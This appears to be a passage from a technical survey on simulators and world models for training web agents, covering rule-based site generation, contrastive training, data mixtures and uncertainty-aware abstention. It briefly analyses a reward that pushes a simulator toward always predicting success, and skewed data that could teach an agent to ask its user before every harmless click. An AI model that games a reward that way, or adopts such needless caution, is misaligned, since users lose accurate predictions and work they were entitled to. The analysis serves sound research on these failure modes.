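GPT-5.1 wrote and checked the rules, and Gemini 3 Pro turned them into working websites. A program then searched the rules for routes to each goal, replayed the routes on the websites and discarded those that failed. The resulting 11,663 sessions on 29 sites averaged about 22 steps and cost $0.04 each. After training on about 16,000 examples from these sessions, a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 27.4% of WebVoyager's tasks on nine live websites, up from 5.6%. The sessions could also train a simulator, because they include the site's internal state at every step.

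If a precondition fails in this design, the simplest option Wu and colleagues give is for the action to do nothing. A real shop would explain the problem, such as an expired card, so a designer would have to write each refusal as a separate rule with its own page.

Deletions also have to persist when the user changes pages. Under the published rules, a new page starts with default values and copies values from the previous page only for fields with the same name. If a user deletes a saved address, visits a help page with no address field and then goes to the checkout, the address would reappear unless the generated website also stores its addresses somewhere else. A single database shared by all pages avoids this problem.

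Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, use the term for something different from the simulators described so far. In their systems, ordinary web code stores the data and applies the rules, and a language model only writes the content. With $z_t$ for the server state, $a_t$ for the action and $s_t$ for the page, each step has two parts:

$$z_{t+1} = f_{\text{code}}(z_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid z_{t+1})$$

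The code determines the outcome before the model writes anything, so the model can report a refused order as confirmed only if it ignores its input. The table shows how such a simulator handles the deletion of a private GitHub repository, using GitHub's published rules. Alice owns the repository and Bob has a fork of it.

| Event | What the code does | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice clicks the final "Delete this repository" button | Checks the name she typed, removes the repository and Bob's fork, and keeps a copy for 90 days | Alice's repository list, without the repository |
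| Alice opens the old address | Finds no record | A "not found" page |
| Bob opens his own list | Finds no fork | Bob's repository list, without the fork |
| Alice tries to restore the repository after 91 days | Finds no copy | A page without a restore option |

A model that predicted these pages from the session's text alone could easily leave Bob's fork in place, because Alice's pages might not mention it. Running the rules is also more reliable than giving them to a language model, because the models Liu and colleagues tested usually updated the stored data incorrectly even when given the code.

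A page written by the model can still be wrong. Feng and colleagues require the model's output to fit a fixed set of fields, which guarantees that the page has a list of repositories but not that the list is correct. Software could copy the repository names from the database and have the model write only the descriptions.

Feng and colleagues' method of keeping content stable would also need to change for a shop. In their travel atlas, a place's coordinates determine the model's random seed, so a returning visitor sees the same page without the system storing it. A deleted album must not come back unchanged, so the content would have to depend on the stored data as well as the address. They present seven demonstrations, including the atlas and a card game, but no shop and no benchmark scores.

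Both designs need somebody to write the correct rules. In one of Feng and colleagues' demonstrations, a sandbox game, a language model invents a rule the first time two materials come into contact, and the software saves it for reuse. In a shop built this way, the model might invent a rule that expired cards work, and the software would apply it to every later purchase. The shop's pages would be consistent, but an agent trained on them would wrongly learn that expired cards are accepted.

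Writing rules is cheap. The state machines for all 29 AutoWebWorld sites cost $57 in model fees, or about $2 each. Knowledge of how real sites behave is much scarcer. GPT-5.1 also checked whether the rules matched real websites, so it could have approved its own mistakes, and the replays tested only whether each AutoWebWorld site followed its rules. A program can also infer rules from experience. Chu and colleagues describe WorldCoder, an agent that writes a Python model of its environment while interacting with it, but it would have to delete something to learn what deletion does.

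A simulator can read a site's rules as text if the site publishes them. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retrieves tutorials and bases the simulated outcomes on them. This could keep a simulator up to date with GitHub's deletion rules without retraining, but it doesn't help with a shop that doesn't publish its reasons for refusing orders.

### Learning from contrasting outcomes

Ordinary training scores a simulator on how well it reproduces the whole next page, most of which would look the same after any click. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* instead trains a model to describe how one action's result differs from another's.

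The model receives a page and an action and writes a short prediction $\hat{y}$. A second language model, acting as judge, sees the prediction and two real pages in random order. One page, $s^{+}$, followed the action, and the other, $s^{-}$, followed a different action on the same starting page. The judge doesn't see the action, so it has to match the prediction to a page. The main part of the reward is

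$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge picks } s^{+} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge picks } s^{-} \end{cases}$$

The paper's 7,730 decision points come from 2,839 WebArena sessions. Each yields four such examples, for a total of 30,920. The table shows how often the judge picked the right page on held-out examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained by matching | 80.8% |
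| WebDreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the same data to write whole pages | 47.8% |

The first model has an advantage because it was trained on the test task with the same judge. Two other judges gave it similar scores, 81.3% and 79.3%, so it hadn't merely learned to produce outputs that the first judge scores highly. The predictions also helped an agent choose actions. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it considered one action at a time, 21.8% when it chose among five, and 28.5% when it also saw the predicted result of each.

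In one of the paper's examples, an agent was choosing a forum for a new post. WebDreamer's model wrongly predicted that the site would submit the post and probably show a confirmation, while the model trained by matching correctly predicted that a list of forums would open.

The same format could pair "Delete" with "Cancel". On a replica, a team would open the confirmation dialog, save a snapshot, click "Delete" and record the result, then restore the snapshot and click "Cancel":

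```
page         "Delete the album Summer? You can't undo this."
action       click "Delete"
true page    album list without "Summer"
other page   album list with "Summer"
```

This is a proposal. The paper doesn't report any such pairs, although its WebArena sessions may include a few by chance.

These pairs would teach a simulator which button is destructive, but little else. "The album has gone" is enough to identify the right page, so the model gets no extra reward for predicting that shared links stop working. Refused orders are harder to learn from. If a shop declines the card and the other page in the pair is the cart, a model that predicts a confirmation has described neither page, and the judge may reward it by chance. A better pair would contrast a confirmation with a declined card after the same click. The model could learn from this pair if the checkout page shows the card's expiry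 date, but not if the outcome depends on a bank balance that the page doesn't show.

When the outcome is hidden, the reward itself encourages optimism. Suppose a shop accepts 90% of orders and nothing on the page reveals which ones. If the judge always matches the prediction to the page it describes, a model that always predicts a confirmation earns an average reward of 0.9. A model that predicts each outcome as often as it occurs earns only

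$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Maximum likelihood training would instead favour the realistic 90–10 split. Matching therefore seems better for comparing buttons before a click than for generating practice sessions, where some orders should fail.

### How many examples, and in what mixture

Training on recorded transitions can improve a simulator. When Ding and colleagues replaced DynaWeb's simulator with the same language model without that training, the agent's success rate on WebArena fell from 31.0% to 20.9%. The trained simulator was still weaker on actions that replace the whole page, as placing an order usually does. About 12% of its predictions for such actions were completely wrong.

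A team might oversample the new purchases and deletions, repeating each one so that menu clicks don't swamp them. Doing this carelessly can make harmless clicks look dangerous. Suppose that on pages that look alike, a click on "Remove" deletes something permanently in a share $p$ of cases and otherwise just hides it. If the team repeats only the permanent deletions $w$ times, the model learns the share

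$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $w = 50$, there are 50 deletions for every 99 harmless clicks, so about 34% of clicks cause a deletion. An agent that practised in this simulator might learn to ask its user before every click on "Remove".

The team can avoid this by repeating every recorded click on "Remove", whatever its outcome. There would then be 50 deletions and 4,950 harmless clicks, so deletions would still make up 1% of the total. In general, weighting examples only by page and action doesn't change the best predictions for each page and action, provided the model is flexible enough. In a real model, heavily repeated examples may still affect predictions for similar buttons.

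For the same reason, the data should include refused orders as well as successful ones. Ding and colleagues removed recordings with "inconsistent state transitions", which could also remove real refusals that looked like recording errors. AutoWebWorld discards failed replays, but it can generate sessions that contain invalid actions.

Liu and colleagues deliberately included failures when they trained a small simulator of software tools. Their 6,230 training examples were 1,000 failed actions, 1,000 successful actions that changed no data, 2,000 with small changes and 2,230 with larger ones. The 4-billion-parameter model predicted the stored data correctly in 45.3% of all test cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of seven much larger general models. An earlier version trained on about 5,000 examples reached 35.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture of examples matters more than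 the number, though the newer set was also about a quarter larger. The model was still nearly always wrong when an action made five or more changes.

A realistic mixture requires knowing how often real sites refuse an action, and a small set of successes provides only a loose limit. If a shop refuses a share $p$ of orders, independently of each other, the chance that $n$ orders all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

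$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 successful orders and no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 successful orders with no refusals. The team could run practice sessions with refusal rates between zero and 3% and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with the rate.

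The rule requires independent trials. Suppose a team places ten orders at each of ten shops, and each shop either accepts all orders of that kind or refuses them all. The team then has ten independent trials rather than 100, and the exact limit is about 26%.

### Abstaining instead of inventing a page

The simulators described so far always produce an answer. The prompt in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* includes the instruction "Do not hedge - commit to a specific prediction." The simulator in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) relies on the language model's general knowledge when it has too few facts about the environment.

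This is risky because an agent will pick whichever action looks best. In the Diplomacy experiments of *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, comparing more candidate moves kept raising the simulator's predicted gain, but not the actual gain in the game.

Offline reinforcement learning has had two standard remedies since 2020. One method, MOPO, lowers the reward for simulated steps about which the model is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

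$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the simulated reward for taking action $a$ on page $s$, $u$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL is stricter and, according to *World Models* (2026), ends the simulated session once the agent leaves the region the data cover.

Suppose the reward is 1 for completing a purchase and 0.5 for asking the user, and the uncertainty about "Place order" is 0.4. After the penalty, the purchase is worth 0.6 with $\lambda = 1$, so the agent learns to buy, but only 0.2 with $\lambda = 2$, so it learns to ask. In simulated robot control, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) likewise found that a larger penalty kept the robot in more familiar situations but lowered its simulated reward. A shopping agent trained with too large a penalty might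 never buy anything.

Measuring the uncertainty is harder than penalizing it. The usual method is to train several copies of the model with different starting weights and data order, then check how far their predictions differ. But copies that all learned from successful orders may each predict a confirmation, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction is safe. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated sessions drifted toward situations familiar from training, so the copies agreed more as their predictions moved further from reality.

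A simulator's predictions can also disagree because the real outcome varies. If it produces seven confirmations and three declined cards in ten attempts, the shop may decline 30% of orders, or the model may lack information about whether this card works. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that varied predictions can mix up these two kinds of uncertainty.

Asking a language model whether it knows the answer isn't reliable either. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test of false statements by language models, includes questions about computer terminals that check whether a model admits uncertainty. It reports that Kimi-K2.6 did worst, failing 73.1% of them.

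Newer methods learn to estimate how reliable each prediction is. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) gives each simulated step a trust score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores over the session. If four ordinary clicks each scored 0.9 and "Place order" scored 0.2, the whole purchase would score about 0.13, and its reward would count for little. In a navigation test, acting on these scores cut the steps needed to reach a goal from 362 to 190. The method relies on the internal structure of a different type of world model, so a text-based web simulator would need its own version.

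The closest test with a language-model simulator comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*. An agent chose a call to a software tool, and the simulator proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The agent accepted the revision only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the estimated advantage of the revision, $B$ is a limit on the simulator's error and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating $S$. The table shows average success on three sets of tool-use tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

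| Rule for accepting revisions | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.7% |
| Pessimistic rule | 76.6% |
| Dual-Frontier | 92.0% |

Trusting the simulator every time was much worse than ignoring it. But the tasks didn't involve website purchases, and calibrating $B$ requires known outcomes. In the basic version of the method, a team measures the simulator's errors on $n$ real cases, adjusts them for the uncertainty the simulator had already predicted, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For 95% reliability, the team uses the adjusted error at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With fewer than 19 cases that position doesn't exist, so even a simulator that abstains needs some real orders. These must also resemble the orders it will later simulate, so 19 successful orders at one shop would be a poor basis for calibrating it on a declined card at another.

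A simpler check for a web simulator would be to search its training data for similar clicks. Unless it found at least 20, from at least five sites, it would return "outcome unknown" instead of a page. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody appears to have tested such a check on purchases or deletions.

The flag would be most useful when an agent looks ahead, because the agent could then ask its user before clicking the real button. If practice sessions stopped at every flagged click, the agent could not learn to complete a purchase, and counting those sessions as failures would teach it to avoid purchases. Passing the click to a replica or to coded rules would let the session continue.

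A team could also use flagged clicks to decide what to record next. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of artificial worlds, where the two worlds in each pair differed only in the result of one action nobody had tried. A program then judged whether the agent or the simulator was at fault for a bad result. It was right 50.25% of the time using the existing records, which is about chance, and every time after targeted trials.
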